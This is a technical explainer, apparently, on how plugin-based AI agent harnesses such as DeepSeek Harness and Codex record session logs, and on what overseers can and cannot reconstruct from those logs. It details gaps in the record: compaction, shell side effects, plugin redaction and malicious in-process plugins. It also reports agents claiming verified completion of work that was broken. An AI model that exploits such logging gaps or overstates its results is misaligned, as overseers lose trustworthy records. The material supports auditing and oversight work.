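# Plugin-based AI agent frameworks and append-only session logs: what can be traced and replayed

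## How an AI agent runs and what an append-only log is

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop so that the model can call tools (read a file, run a command, send an email) and act on the results. In a plugin-based framework, the harness consists of parts that a developer can replace individually, including the connection to the model and the storage. The framework records each step of the agent's work in a session log, an ordered list of events. The log is append-only, which means that the framework adds events but never changes or deletes them. The best-known example of such a framework is DeepSeek Harness, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026. The agent can use the log to resume work after a crash, and a person can use it to find out what the agent did, though a log that is good enough for recovery may not be good enough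 as evidence.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness builds a list of inputs for the model: general instructions, the available tools and their parameters, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the request and its output to the list under a shared identifier, and sends the whole list back to the model. The turn ends when the model returns a message with no further tool request. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and its main product is often the edited files on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

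Codex resends the full history with each request, so the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, put the same cycle into three equations, where Tₜ is the transcript at round t:

xₜ = ω(π(Tₜ)),  aₜ = χ(xₜ),  Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ · ρ(aₜ)

The function π extracts the message history from the transcript, ω builds the model's input xₜ from that history, χ is the model call, and ρ turns the output into a new entry. The dot denotes appending that entry to the transcript. Because χ takes only xₜ, anything that carries over from one round to the next must be in the transcript or in the software that reads it.

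A model accepts a limited amount of text per call, known as its context window. When the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces the list with a shorter one that stands in for it, a process called compaction. The older messages drop out of the model's input, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that they can be recovered only if the system has stored them somewhere else.

### Harness and plugin

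Suppose a user asks an agent to rename the holiday photographs in a folder by date. The model can only produce text, so it outputs a request to list the files and later a request to rename them. The harness carries out these requests on the disk, returns the results to the model and tracks the job's progress. The part of the harness that reads the folder is a plugin if the owner can replace it with one that reads an online album without changing anything else.

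One reason to build a harness this way is that models change faster than the code around them. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks prematurely as it neared the end of its context window, so it added resets to the harness. The next model to run in that harness, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, and the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic has since split its hosted agents into a session log, a harness and a sandbox (the closed environment where the model's code runs), each behind a fixed interface, so that its engineers can replace one without changing the others.

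Replaceable parts make the record harder to read, because the harness may change from one day to the next. Jia and colleagues therefore require that adding or removing a capability leave a record that outlives the process that made the change. Faults in the framework add to the difficulty. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 5,669 bug reports from five widely used frameworks. In 76% of them the main symptom was incorrect functionality, and 92% surfaced while the agent was carrying out its task. Task execution is a broad stage, and public bug reports are not a random sample of faults, but the pattern suggests that a faulty framework often keeps running and does the wrong thing, which a crash report will not catch.

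### Why the state has to outlive the process

A crash, a restart or a lost connection will eventually interrupt a run that lasts for hours or days. Anthropic's hosted agents at first kept everything in one container, an isolated environment on a server, so if the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could monitor a session only through a live stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a dropped packet and a failed container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container, which often held user data.

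Anthropic then moved the session log out of the harness. The harness now writes events to the log as it works, and if it fails, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log contains every model call, tool call and result, and the company claims it can reconstruct a whole run from the log at any point. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the importance of the claim depends on what "reconstruct" covers.

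*Durable Functions* (Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues, 2021) explains that mainstream programming languages offer no general way to save a running program, because its state is scattered across variables, the current position in the code and objects that outside libraries manage. A list of events is much easier to write to disk, and saving it is enough if the program can recover its state from the list.

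### Computing state from events

Programmers call the technique event sourcing. The rule, as Martin Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) sets it out, is that every change to the state goes through an event, and that the system keeps all the events in order. The current state is then something to compute:

Sₜ = fold(e₁ … eₜ)

A fold starts from an empty state S₀ and applies one fixed rule f to each event in turn, so that Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, eₜ). For a bank account the rule is addition:

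| Entry | Event | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Deposit | +$100 | $100 |
| e₂ | Payment to a shop | −$30 | $70 |
| e₃ | Same payment again, by mistake | −$30 | $40 |
| e₄ | Correction of e₃ | +$30 | $70 |

The balance is $70 after both e₂ and e₄. A bank that kept only that figure could not show that a mistake had happened, when it happened or whether anyone had corrected it. It also could not explain why a $50 payment bounced in the meantime. The bank could work out all of this, along with the balance at any earlier point, from the four entries, but it could not reconstruct the entries from the balance.

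The way the bank writes an entry determines whether that entry alone is enough to reverse the change. Fowler compares "add $10 to the account" with "set the account to $110". Subtracting $10 reverses the first, but the second does not contain the old value needed to reverse it. Folding a long log takes time, so a system may save a snapshot Sₖ and fold only the events after it. The system can delete the snapshot and recompute it from the log.

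All of this depends on f staying the same. In Fowler's example, a fee is $10 before 18 November and $15 afterwards. The software has to apply the old rule to the old events, or a rebuild will produce incorrect balances. In a plugin-based agent, f is replaceable code, so folding the same log with a newer plugin may give a message list that the model never received. An investigator therefore needs to know which version of the code was running as well as what went into the log.

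### Session log, checkpoint and monitoring trace

Because people use the word "log" loosely, two other records are easy to mistake for a session log. The first is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state at one moment. LangGraph, a framework that arranges an agent's steps as a graph, saves checkpoints and resumes an interrupted run from the latest one, according to Jia and colleagues. Loading a checkpoint is quick, but two checkpoints taken an hour apart may not show what happened between them.

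A monitoring trace consists of timed spans, each recording when one operation started and ended and which larger operation it belongs to. Developers collect traces to find the step that was slow or failed. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) criticizes most agent frameworks for treating logging this way, as a by-product of the computation. Nakajima's own runtime, ActiveGraph, makes the log the source of truth and computes the agent's working state as a fold over it, applying each entry in order.

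An event-sourced agent cannot resume if its session log is deleted, but losing a monitoring trace does not affect how it runs. This is a practical way to tell the two apart. The agent's dependence on the log also gives an overseer (anyone who must establish what an agent did, from the user to an auditor, incident investigator or regulator) a modest reason to trust the log. If the harness fails to record a tool result, the input it later rebuilds from the log will be wrong, and somebody may notice. This reason applies only to entries the agent needs in order to continue, which do not include a record of who approved a command.

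Real systems mix these forms. Fowler allows for designs in which the current state is the official record and the event log is kept only for audit. In such a design, a gap in the log can go unnoticed for years.

### From ledgers to durable execution

Accountants kept append-only records long before computers. In the ACM Queue article *Immutability Changes Everything*, Pat Helland observes that a ledger keeps all its entries and that accountants correct one only by adding another, as the bank does with e₄. Databases follow the same principle. A transaction log records every change, and Helland calls this log "the truth". The tables that users query are in effect a cache of the latest values.

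Durable-execution engines apply the idea to running programs. Temporal's *Who we are* traces them back to Amazon's Simple Workflow Service, which Maxim Fateev and Samar Abbas worked on in 2009. Abbas later wrote the Durable Task Framework at Microsoft, and in 2015 the two created Cadence at Uber, which led to their company, Temporal. Fateev gave SE Radio much the same history, and Burckhardt and colleagues confirm the Microsoft part, writing that Azure's Durable Functions builds on Abbas's framework.

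Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* shows the mechanism with a pizza order. The program adds up the price, looks up the distance to the customer, waits thirty minutes and sends a bill. If the process running it fails after the lookup, another process fetches the history once a timeout has passed (ten seconds by default) and reruns the program from the start with the original input. When the code reaches the distance lookup, the engine finds the matching entry in the history and returns the stored answer instead of repeating the lookup. After the last matching entry, the program resumes normal execution and sends the bill.

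The method works only if the code is deterministic, meaning the same input always leads to the same commands in the same order. Temporal gives the example of a program that draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer. The replay draws 14 and goes straight to the next task, but the history has a timer at that point, so the engine cannot continue. Language model calls are also unpredictable, so Temporal keeps them out of the deterministic part and has the engine store their results. *Events*, part of the product documentation of the French AI company Mistral AI, describes the same arrangement.

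Burckhardt and colleagues proved that the approach is sound for an idealised model of Durable Functions by showing that, when the code is deterministic, storing the history is equivalent to storing the intermediate states. Their model leaves out calls to external services. A process that retries a step may repeat such a call, and the repetition can be visible outside the system. This omission matters a lot for agents, because they send emails and make purchases through these calls.

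Fowler had encountered this problem in ordinary business software. A system that replays a payment must not send the money again, and if it replays a 5 December event on 20 December, it needs the exchange rate from 5 December. His solution was a gateway between the program and external systems that blocks outgoing messages during a replay and stores the answers to earlier queries.

### What an overseer needs to know

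To resume a run, a system only needs to rebuild the correct state from the log. An overseer wants to know what the model saw, what it did, what changed in the world, and why the model acted as it did.

At a given step, the model receives the exact input left after compaction and any other editing. Even a complete log on the user's machine may not contain that input. Bolin explains that in Codex, OpenAI's server assembles the final prompt from the items the harness sends and controls the content of the system message, which ranks above all other instructions.

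The question of what the agent did looks like the easiest of the four to answer. Answering it requires the tool calls in order, with their arguments, including any that failed or that a person refused.

Changes in the world are harder to establish from the log. In Anthropic's design, every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string of text, which the log can keep. If the string reads "email sent", the log contains a report that an email was sent, and anyone who wants to know whether it arrived has to check a mail server.

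Nakajima's runtime can attach to an event a pointer to the event that triggered it. An investigator can follow these pointers from a sentence in a finished memo back to the model call that produced it, but they don't show why the model answered as it did. Codex does keep the model's reasoning between calls, as a summary that a user can read in the file and an encrypted block that OpenAI can decrypt on its servers.

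## What agent frameworks write to the session log

A framework's documentation describes what its developers meant to record in the session log, its source code shows what one version does, and a log file from a real run shows what that version wrote. DeepSeek Harness is a good first case because all three are available. The details may soon be out of date, since DeepSeek calls the software a developer preview and announces breaking changes.

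### The parts of DeepSeek Harness

DeepSeek Harness (dsh) is a TypeScript program that developers run on their own machines, through a web page or the command line. Its core is Cordis, a small kernel that loads and unloads plugins and tracks their dependencies. DeepSeek claims that plugins provide every capability of the agent, including the model connection, sessions, control loop and user interface, and that developers can swap any plugin in a configuration file without changing the source code.

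One of the repository's own documents, capability-seams.md, is more exact. The software company noze read it three days after the release, and noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) reports that it lists 56 services and gives each a role:

| Role | Services | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Seam | 26 | Connection to the model |
| Core | 29 | Session log, agent registry, tool registry |
| Bundle | 1 | Agent loop |

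A seam is a place where the project intends developers to add their own code. According to an article on the Russian technology site Habr, a complete seam consists of an interface, an implementation and something that uses it. For example, the model's file tools can work with either a local disk or a remote sandbox through the same interface.

Fewer than half of the services are intended extension points, and the session log is not one of them. This is compatible with DeepSeek's claim. The Chinese blogger 小马过河R (2026), in *不只是又一个 Agent 框架*, cites official documentation that names the session log among the plugins a configuration can replace. DeepSeek seems to invite developers to replace the model connection and merely allow them to replace the log. That suits an overseer, because if many developers rewrote the log, it would come in many formats. But "core" is only a label in a document and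 doesn't prevent replacement. Jia and colleagues point out that the log and all the plugins run in a single Node.js process, so a fault that kills the process also stops the recording.

The agent loop is easy to replace. According to noze, four lines in a 451-line configuration file mount it, and developers can change them to use a different loop. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH*, an independent reading of the code, contrasts this with Codex, where a function compiled into the program fixes the order of operations. Developers can attach their own code at set points, but they cannot change that order without rebuilding the program.

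The version number is enough to identify the loop that ran in Codex, but for dsh an investigator also needs the configuration from the time of the run. A command-line option prints the current configuration, which an operator could save with every session. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study that uses a modified copy of dsh to tune optimisation software, takes a similar precaution by giving each session its own home directory, list of permitted tools and configuration file.

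*Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a standard format for session logs that requires the name and version of the harness. The producer reports the version itself, and even a correct version may not be enough to find the source code behind the log. For example, on 16 August, noze found that the newest dsh release candidate on npm, the public registry from which most users install the program, had no matching commit in the public source history.

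### Turns, steps and events

dsh divides a session into turns and steps. A step is one request to the model together with the tool calls that come out of it and their results. A turn begins when the harness takes in the user's input, and it may contain any number of steps, including none. Within a turn, according to Habr's account of the repository's architecture document, the harness goes through much the same cycle as Codex, one step after another.

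The harness produces several kinds of event. Session events are durable facts that go into the log, such as a user message, a tool result or a change of permissions. Agent events exist only while the work is in progress. For example, the harness emits one just before a request goes out, and plugins can inspect, change or stop the request. Capability events do a similar job inside one subsystem, such as the file system. Plugin authors are supposed to use a session event for any information that must survive a reload or a replay.

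This leaves some of the record to the judgement of plugin authors. Suppose a plugin uses a live event to cancel a step because the agent has used up its budget. The log will show that the turn ended, but it may not show which plugin ended it or why unless the plugin also writes a session event.

Atlas Cloud's *DeepSeek Harness Review* describes the session logs that dsh writes to disk. The company, which sells access to AI models, had dsh build a web page that tracks the International Space Station three times, using the same model with different settings. Each session produced a compressed file with one event per line. A 15-step run produced 606 events and a 36-step run produced 1,709, an average of more than 40 per step in each run. This is probably partly because the harness logs the model's output in small pieces as it arrives.

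The request header event contains the settings that the harness sent with a request. Atlas Cloud used it to investigate why one run took 422 seconds and another only 153. The slow run's header contained no output length limit, and the model wrote 72,420 characters of reasoning in that run, compared with 6,094 in the faster one. The harness had also inferred incorrectly, from the server's web address, how to request a given level of reasoning. This is one case from a vendor testing its own service, but anyone with the log file could make the same check.

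### From tool call to logged result

A tool call passes through a pipeline before its result reaches the log. When the model requests a shell command, plugins can first examine the arguments and reject the call. The permission settings then determine whether the user has to approve it. After the command runs, plugins can act on the output. According to Habr, the harness writes the durable result only after that step.

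Because of this order, the log contains the output after any changes by plugins. If a plugin removes a password, neither the model nor a later reader of the log sees it. The same is true of an error message removed by mistake. Habr mentions redaction as something a plugin could add at this stage, which suggests that dsh records tool output in full unless someone installs such a plugin. dsh keeps access keys out of its model settings, which only refer to a credential store or an environment variable. But if the agent runs a command that prints the environment variables, a key stored there can still end up in a tool result.

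Approval and sandboxing are separate settings. Under one preset, the agent can write only inside its workspace and has to ask the user for approval. Under another, called danger-full-access, it has full access and never asks. A log with no approvals may therefore mean that the user had turned off approval requests. Permission changes are session events, so the log should show whether this happened during the session.

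### The rule that whatever reaches the model must be in the log

According to Habr, the main rule for dsh's log is "model-visible means logged", meaning that anything in a request to the model must be recoverable from the session events. DeepSeek's own list of what is logged covers system prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, subagent scheduling (subagents are agents started by the main one), and every context injection (text the harness adds to the model's input). The web interface's Trajectory view lets users inspect these records by source, so they can tell text they typed from text the harness inserted.

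dsh doesn't keep the conversation as a separate document. A function called deriveMessages() computes it from the events, as 小马过河R explains, and so plays the part of π in the equations of Jia and colleagues. OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, has something in common with this design. Its code describes agents as stateless and fully defined by their configuration, so the history of a run has to be somewhere else.

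*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026), which compares the architecture of three harnesses, reports that dsh uses a runtime assertion to check that whatever the model sees can be rebuilt from the log. A plugin that adds text to the model's input without logging it should therefore cause an error instead of an unnoticed gap in the log.

The check stops where the request leaves the harness, so it misses anything the model's host adds afterwards, as OpenAI does for Codex. The rule also covers what the model saw but not why the harness chose to show it. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* gives the example of the context manager, which decides which messages to keep and which to compress. The internal state behind those decisions typically isn't written to the session log.

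### Ten events from one run

Suppose the developer of a small online shop asks an agent to fix a failing test, a short program that checks whether the pricing code works, and then to email the shop's owner. The log might look like this:

| Event | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | Fix the failing test, then email the owner |
| 2 | Tool call | Shell: run_tests.sh |
| 3 | Tool result | 41 passed, 1 failed. Discount test expected 90, got 110. See price.py, line 12: price + discount |
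| 4 | Tool call | Edit price.py, line 12: change + to − |
| 5 | Tool result | File edited |
| 6 | Tool call | Shell: run_tests.sh |
| 7 | Tool result | 42 passed. Warning: a large discount makes the price negative |
| 8 | Compaction | Summary in place of events 2–7: "price.py added the discount instead of subtracting it. Fixed. All tests pass." |
| 9 | Tool call | Email to the owner: "The discount test passes now." |
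| 10 | Tool result | Email sent |

The table leaves out the markers for turns and steps, the model's reasoning and its closing message. It also leaves out the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which are sizable. In Atlas Cloud's runs, the first request was about 11,000 tokens (units of text, mostly shorter than a word) before the agent had done anything. A real session would also run much longer than the one in the table before the harness compacted it.

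Leaving the system prompt aside, the model's input changes as follows:

| Point in the run | Messages the model receives |
|---|---|
| After event 7, before compaction | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| After event 8 | 1, summary from 8 |
| After event 10 | 1, summary from 8, 9, 10 |

In the notation used earlier, with s for the summary:

π(e₁ … e₇) = (e₁, …, e₇)

π(e₁ … e₈) = (e₁, s)

Event 8 adds one entry to the log but reduces the history that the model receives from seven messages to two. dsh works in a similar way. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* describes an operation that hides a span of events from the model and keeps the originals in the log.

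Suppose the owner finds out about the warning and complains that the email did not mention it. The projection shows that when the model wrote the email, its input consisted of the user's request and the summary, which omits the warning, so the warning was lost in compaction. Somebody who reads the log from top to bottom may instead conclude that the agent deliberately left it out, because event 7 contains it. An investigator can establish what happened only if the log contains the original events, the summary, and the point at which the summary replaced them.

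The summary may be wrong, because a model usually writes it. *Beyond the Black Box* lists compaction among dsh's calls to the model. A reader can check the summary in event 8 against events 2 to 7 for as long as the framework keeps those events.

### Compaction and record-keeping in other frameworks

SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, looked for compactions in 8,058 sessions with coding agents and found them in 8.8% of sessions (about 700), with between three and four compactions each. The share was 17.4% for Codex and 4.4% for Claude. In 79% of cases, the compaction came in the middle of the agent's loop rather than when the user sent a message, so many users probably did not notice that the model had lost part of its history. TraceLab identified compactions by drops in input size of 64,000 tokens or more, so these figures leave out smaller ones.

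*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* ranks the session records of three harnesses by how strictly they follow the append-only principle. DeepAgents, which LangChain built on its LangGraph framework, ranks lowest. It records changes to the agent's state and treats compaction as a view of them. Pi, a smaller harness, comes next, with append-only entries and some separately stored values. The study puts dsh first because its log is event-sourced and because of the assertion. None of the three lets an outsider check whether anyone has altered the record.

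The design notes of Pixir (2026), a small harness, describe a full procedure for compaction. Pixir adds an event that summarizes the older history, without deleting or rewriting anything. It builds the next request from the latest summary and all the events after the last one that the summary covers. If an old tool call has no result, the model's provider may reject the whole request, so Pixir inserts a synthetic result. The model then receives text that no tool returned, and a reader who rebuilds the model's input from the log without knowing this rule will get a slightly different input.

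Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes its transcripts to files on the user's machine. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* documents a program that collects these files and relies on Claude Code only appending to them. In a first pass over 60 main transcripts and 2,851 subagent transcripts, the developers never saw a file get shorter. They say this is not proof, and their program compares each file's size and ending with what it read before. There were nearly 48 subagent files for every main one, so an overseer who opens only the main transcript may miss a lot of the work.

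Cloudflare offers developers a session store that agents can search, where compaction summarises older messages without losing the underlying data. It keeps a second store for what it calls context memory, such as the agent's identity and facts it has learned, and adds these to the system prompt. If a learned fact later changes, the conversation alone will not show what earlier prompts contained, so an overseer would also need the history of the memory.

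Developers can also let the model provider handle compaction. In a code example from OpenAI, the developer sets the service to compact the context when the conversation passes 200,000 tokens. With the hosted version of Codex, OpenAI runs the whole harness. OpenAI's *Architecture* explains that the company runs the loop and maintains the session, while the customer's software submits tasks and receives events and results. The customer's own copy of the record then consists of what OpenAI sends back.

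The table below compares these systems. The rows on Codex CLI (the version that runs on the user's machine) and Managed Agents (Anthropic's hosted service) draw on the accounts by Bolin and Anthropic discussed earlier.

| System | What it keeps | What the record lacks or depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | System prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, injected text; original events survive compaction | Shares one process with all plugins; an added plugin can redact results before logging |
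| LangGraph, DeepAgents | Saved states; in DeepAgents, changes to the state, with compaction as a view | Two saved states may not show what happened in between |
| Pi | Append-only entries and separate stored values | Private files that can change |
| Claude Code | Transcripts that grow only by appending, as far as anyone has observed | Subagents have files of their own |
| Codex CLI | Messages, tool calls and results; reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block | OpenAI's server assembles the final prompt |
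| Hosted Codex | A session that OpenAI maintains | The customer relies on the events OpenAI returns |
| Managed Agents | Every model call, tool call and result, stored outside the harness | Rests on Anthropic's description of its own service |
| Cloudflare | Conversation data, including what compaction has summarised | Context memory is separate from the conversation |
| Pixir | The full log, with each compaction as an event | The model may receive synthetic tool results |

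### Traces for monitoring services

Companies that run many agents often look at monitoring traces before session logs. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that lets tools from different vendors produce and read such traces. According to SigNoz's *DeepSeek Harness Monitoring*, dsh has no built-in OpenTelemetry export, so companies that want it have to install a plugin. SigNoz's plugin records each turn as a trace, with timed entries for the agent loop, each model call and each tool execution. The model call entries include the number of tokens and the time to the first token.

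Products differ in how much content their traces include. Braintrust's *DeepSeek Harness* describes a plugin whose top-level entry for a turn contains the user's messages, the agent's final text, token totals and the reason the turn stopped. In that entry, the example above would appear as a request followed by a closing message, and a reader would have to open the entries underneath to learn more.

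NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo model-serving software, describes an optional record of the timing, status and output size of tool calls. For event 7, such a record would show that the tests ran, how long they took and that they returned a line or two of text, but it would not include the warning. NVIDIA calls these traces "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log". The same is true of many other traces, so a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing happened.

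A harness can also send session logs to its maker. *Beyond the Black Box* mentions that its modified copy of dsh omits the automatic uploads of session logs and lists of installed plugins.

### What happens outside the model's view

DeepSeek promises a record of everything sent to the model, but much of what an agent sets in motion is never sent to it. In event 6, the agent runs the script run_tests.sh. Before running the tests, the script might download forty packages, start a server, empty a database and delete a folder of temporary files. The model gets back one line about the tests, and logging that line is enough to satisfy dsh's rule. If a wrong address in a settings file causes the script to empty the shop's real customer database, events 6 and 7 look the same as in a harmless run.

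The edit in event 4 is much easier to interpret, because the tool does one thing and its arguments show the change. So a log is more informative when an agent uses narrow tools than when it does everything through the shell. The share of shell commands can vary even when the task and the model stay the same. In Atlas Cloud's tests, they made up 2 of 14 tool calls in one run and 19 of 35 in another. dsh also has a minimal mode whose only tools are a shell and a file editor.

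Output from background jobs may also be missing from the log. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a benchmark for building computer games with agents, lists the tools that dsh offers by default on Windows. One runs commands in the background, and another reads their output. If the agent starts a job and never reads its output, that output never enters the model's input, so the rule doesn't require the harness to log it.

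dsh's code mode raises a similar problem. In this mode, the model writes a program that carries out several rounds of tool calls. 小马过河R notes that this greatly reduces the number of tokens the model uses, presumably because the intermediate results no longer pass through it. Whether they still reach the log depends on how the harness treats the calls that the program makes. If each one goes through the normal tool pipeline, it can leave an event of its own. If only the program's final output comes back, the log may contain one result for dozens of actions.

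Some of the state that affects a tool call is also outside the log. When a developer reuses a session through dsh's Python interface, the session keeps its shell process, including the current folder, variables and functions. The command in event 6 may therefore depend on a variable that the agent set hours before. An investigator can look for the command that set it. But scripts and people can also change other things that matter, such as files and installed software. If the shop's owner edits another line of price.py between events 5 and 6, the agent's tests run on the changed file, but the log doesn't record the edit.

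An overseer who needs to know what changed has to check the files' version history or the database's own transaction log. In Atlas Cloud's three runs, each agent reported that it was done and listed what it had verified, but two of the three pages were broken. In the fastest run, the agent had checked its work with a command that tests only whether the code is valid JavaScript. The code was valid, but it put the space station's marker in the corner of the map and didn't draw the station's trail. Atlas Cloud found these errors by opening the page in a browser.

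## What the proofs say about replacing parts of a running agent

In dsh, a developer or the agent itself can add, remove or replace plugins while the agent works, so the harness may change during a session. Cordis, the plugin system that makes this possible, comes with a mathematical model. In *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026) use the model to prove that, under certain assumptions, plugins can be added and later removed without leaving anything behind in the running program. Two of the three authors work at DeepSeek. Removing plugins this cleanly helps the agent keep working, but makes it harder to find out later which plugins it used.

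### Changes that carry their own undo

A plugin changes the program that loads it, for example by registering a tool, starting a timer or opening a database connection. Removing the plugin should reverse these changes, but many systems can do so only by restarting. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, runs extensions in one shared process and has to restart that process to remove an extension that contains code. Shi and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most installed extensions contain code.

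In Cordis, the plugin's author supplies an undo step, called an inverse, with every change. A change is a function e that takes the current state γ of the shared environment and returns a new state δ together with an inverse g:

e(γ) = (δ, g),  where g(δ) = γ

This is a revertible effect. The runtime combines the inverses into one function φ, which at first does nothing. After two changes, φ = g₁ ∘ g₂, so unloading the plugin runs g₂ and then g₁, and each inverse acts on the state that its own change produced. If γ₀ is the state before the plugin loaded and γ is the current state, then φ(γ) = γ₀ at every point. If a further change with inverse g turns γ into δ, the new combined inverse still restores γ₀, because φ(g(δ)) = φ(γ) = γ₀.

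A plugin's inverse may run after another plugin has changed the same state. Suppose a harness allows three retries. Plugin A sets the limit to 5, and its inverse sets it back to 3. Plugin B then sets the limit to 10, and its inverse sets it back to 5. Removing B and then A restores the limit of 3. Removing A first sets the limit to 3 while B is still running, and removing B then sets it to 5, even though both plugins are gone. If A had instead added 2 and B had added 5, with inverses that subtract the same amounts, removing them in either order would restore the limit of 3.

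The proofs therefore require that changes by different plugins commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, and that the inverses of those changes commute too. A list of event listeners meets this requirement if each plugin adds and removes only its own entry, but a chain in which each plugin alters a request before passing it on does not. A harness may well contain such chains. If one plugin removes passwords from tool output and another shortens it, the result can depend on which goes first, so the developer has to set the order, for example by declaring a dependency.

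Even a correct inverse rarely restores a computer's exact earlier state. For instance, freeing a block of memory does not restore the earlier memory layout. Shi and colleagues therefore treat two states as the same if no sequence of the operations available to plugins can distinguish them. They call this observational equivalence and write it as ≃.

### Swapping a model adapter, then a tool

Each plugin also declares which services it needs and which it may provide. Cordis starts a plugin once other active plugins provide everything it needs, and stops it when one of those services disappears or changes provider. Shi and colleagues call these requirements reactive coeffects; a plainer name is "reactive dependencies".

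Suppose the developer of the online shop switches the agent to another company's model in mid-session. The connection to a model is a plugin called an adapter, and in this simplified example the agent loop depends on it directly:

| Stage | Old adapter | Agent loop | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active | Active | Not loaded |
| 2 | Unloading: closed to new users, still readable by the loop | Active | Not loaded |
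| 3 | Unloading: waits for the loop | Unloading: runs its inverses | Not loaded |
| 4 | Unloading: runs its inverses | Inactive | Not loaded |
| 5 | Removed | Inactive | Loading |
| 6 | Removed | Loading, then active | Active |

The old adapter waits in stage 3 because the loop may need it in order to shut down properly, for example to return an open connection. The restarted loop should be able to continue the conversation, since dsh computes the message list from the session log, which the swap doesn't change. The swap doesn't undo any request that the old adapter had already sent to its provider.

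The developer could avoid restarting the loop by using a service broker, a plugin that stays in place and passes each request to one of several adapters. The broker may choose by load or in rotation. With two adapters active at once, even a perfect list of active plugins would not show which model answered at a given step, so the log has to record the model for each request.

Next, the developer replaces version 1.0 of the email tool, which sometimes picks the wrong address, with version 1.1. The loop keeps running because it depends on the tool registry and not on any single tool. The inverse from version 1.0 deletes its registry entry, and version 1.1 adds a new one. The next request to the model then contains version 1.1's description.

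### What the theorems guarantee

Shi and colleagues define nine rules for adding, starting, stopping and removing plugins. Their theorems cover every sequence of steps that the rules allow:

| Property | What the theorem guarantees | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | After a plugin unloads, the shared state is equivalent to what the other plugins' steps alone would have produced | The plugin did not load other plugins that ran in the meantime |
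| Dependencies | A plugin starts only when everything it needs is available, and a provider withdraws a service only after its users have stopped | None |
| Progress | Starting and stopping comes to an end, and no plugin gets stuck halfway | No circular dependencies; finitely many plugin instances and loading steps |
| Confluence | The same requests to add and remove plugins lead to equivalent final states, whatever order the runtime works in | No circular dependencies; every plugin provides all it declares; no plugin fails while loading |

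Confluence means that different sequences of steps lead to the same final state. Formally, the theorem compares runs with the same requests, but Shi and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that a program's "dynamic history leaves no trace". By this they mean that if an operator adds a plugin, removes it, replaces another and then undoes the replacement, the program ends up as if it had loaded the final configuration from scratch.

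All the proofs share three assumptions that are missing from the table and that Cordis does not enforce. The inverse a plugin's author writes for a change must undo that change, operations on a shared service must commute, and plugins must make all their changes through Cordis. A plugin that leaves a timer running or writes directly to a global variable breaks the guarantee, perhaps without an error message.

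The other assumptions are easier to check. Two plugins that need each other never start, and the runtime can report this from their declarations. Loading failures matter because they can depend on timing. A plugin can fail to load in one run because another program is using the network port it needs, then load in the next run because the port is free, so the two runs end in different states.

The practical evidence is Koishi, a chatbot framework built on Cordis, for which developers have written more than 4,000 plugins over four years. Koishi uses version 3 of Cordis, while the paper describes version 4. Shi and colleagues claim only that Koishi shows the approach exists and has users, and leave a comparison with other designs to future work. The theorems are about the rules, so a bug in the TypeScript code could still leave something behind after a plugin is removed.

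### What the system boundary leaves out

The model covers only locations inside the system boundary. A location is inside if only the program can change it and the program can restore its earlier state. This includes a scratch file in a private folder but excludes a file that other programs also write to.

Many operations can only be partly undone. When a program opens a file, it gets a handle, and closing the file reverses that step by taking the handle away. But if the program has written bytes through the handle, the write has no inverse once others can read them. Similarly, Cordis can remove the email tool but can't recall the emails that the tool has already sent.

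Shi and colleagues describe two ways to handle such output. The program can hold the output back until it is certain that the step won't be undone, or it can compensate afterwards, for example by refunding a charge. Compensation restores the earlier situation only in a looser sense than ≃, so the proofs about several plugins don't automatically apply to it.

Access control has a similar limit. Cordis raises an error when a plugin uses the standard method to reach a service it did not declare. An operator can review the declarations before loading the plugin and attach restrictions, such as read-only access to a database. But a lower-level lookup in Cordis skips the declaration check, and malicious code in the same process can bypass such checks altogether by reaching the underlying objects. Shi and colleagues therefore want untrusted plugins to run in a separate sandbox. In dsh, the session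 log is in the same process as the plugins, so a malicious plugin might be able to interfere with the log too.

### Plugins in separate processes

Codex keeps plugins out of its process. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* describes a Codex plugin as a folder of instructions, scripts and settings, from which the harness launches separate programs when it needs them. The operating system cleans up after a program that ends. But such a plugin cannot change how the harness works, and other plugins cannot call it directly. dsh allows both, but plugin developers have to register every change, write its inverse and declare dependencies.

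Jia and colleagues want replaceable parts and separate processes at once. They point out that the Cordis proofs assume a single process and guarantee nothing once components and records are spread over several. In their design every plugin is a process, and no process acts as the host. They give four conditions:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| C1, state placement | x = ω(S), with S outside every model call |
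| C2, record carrier | ρ_C(aᵢ) ≃ gᵢ for all i ⇒ Φ_C(T) ≃ Φ_D |
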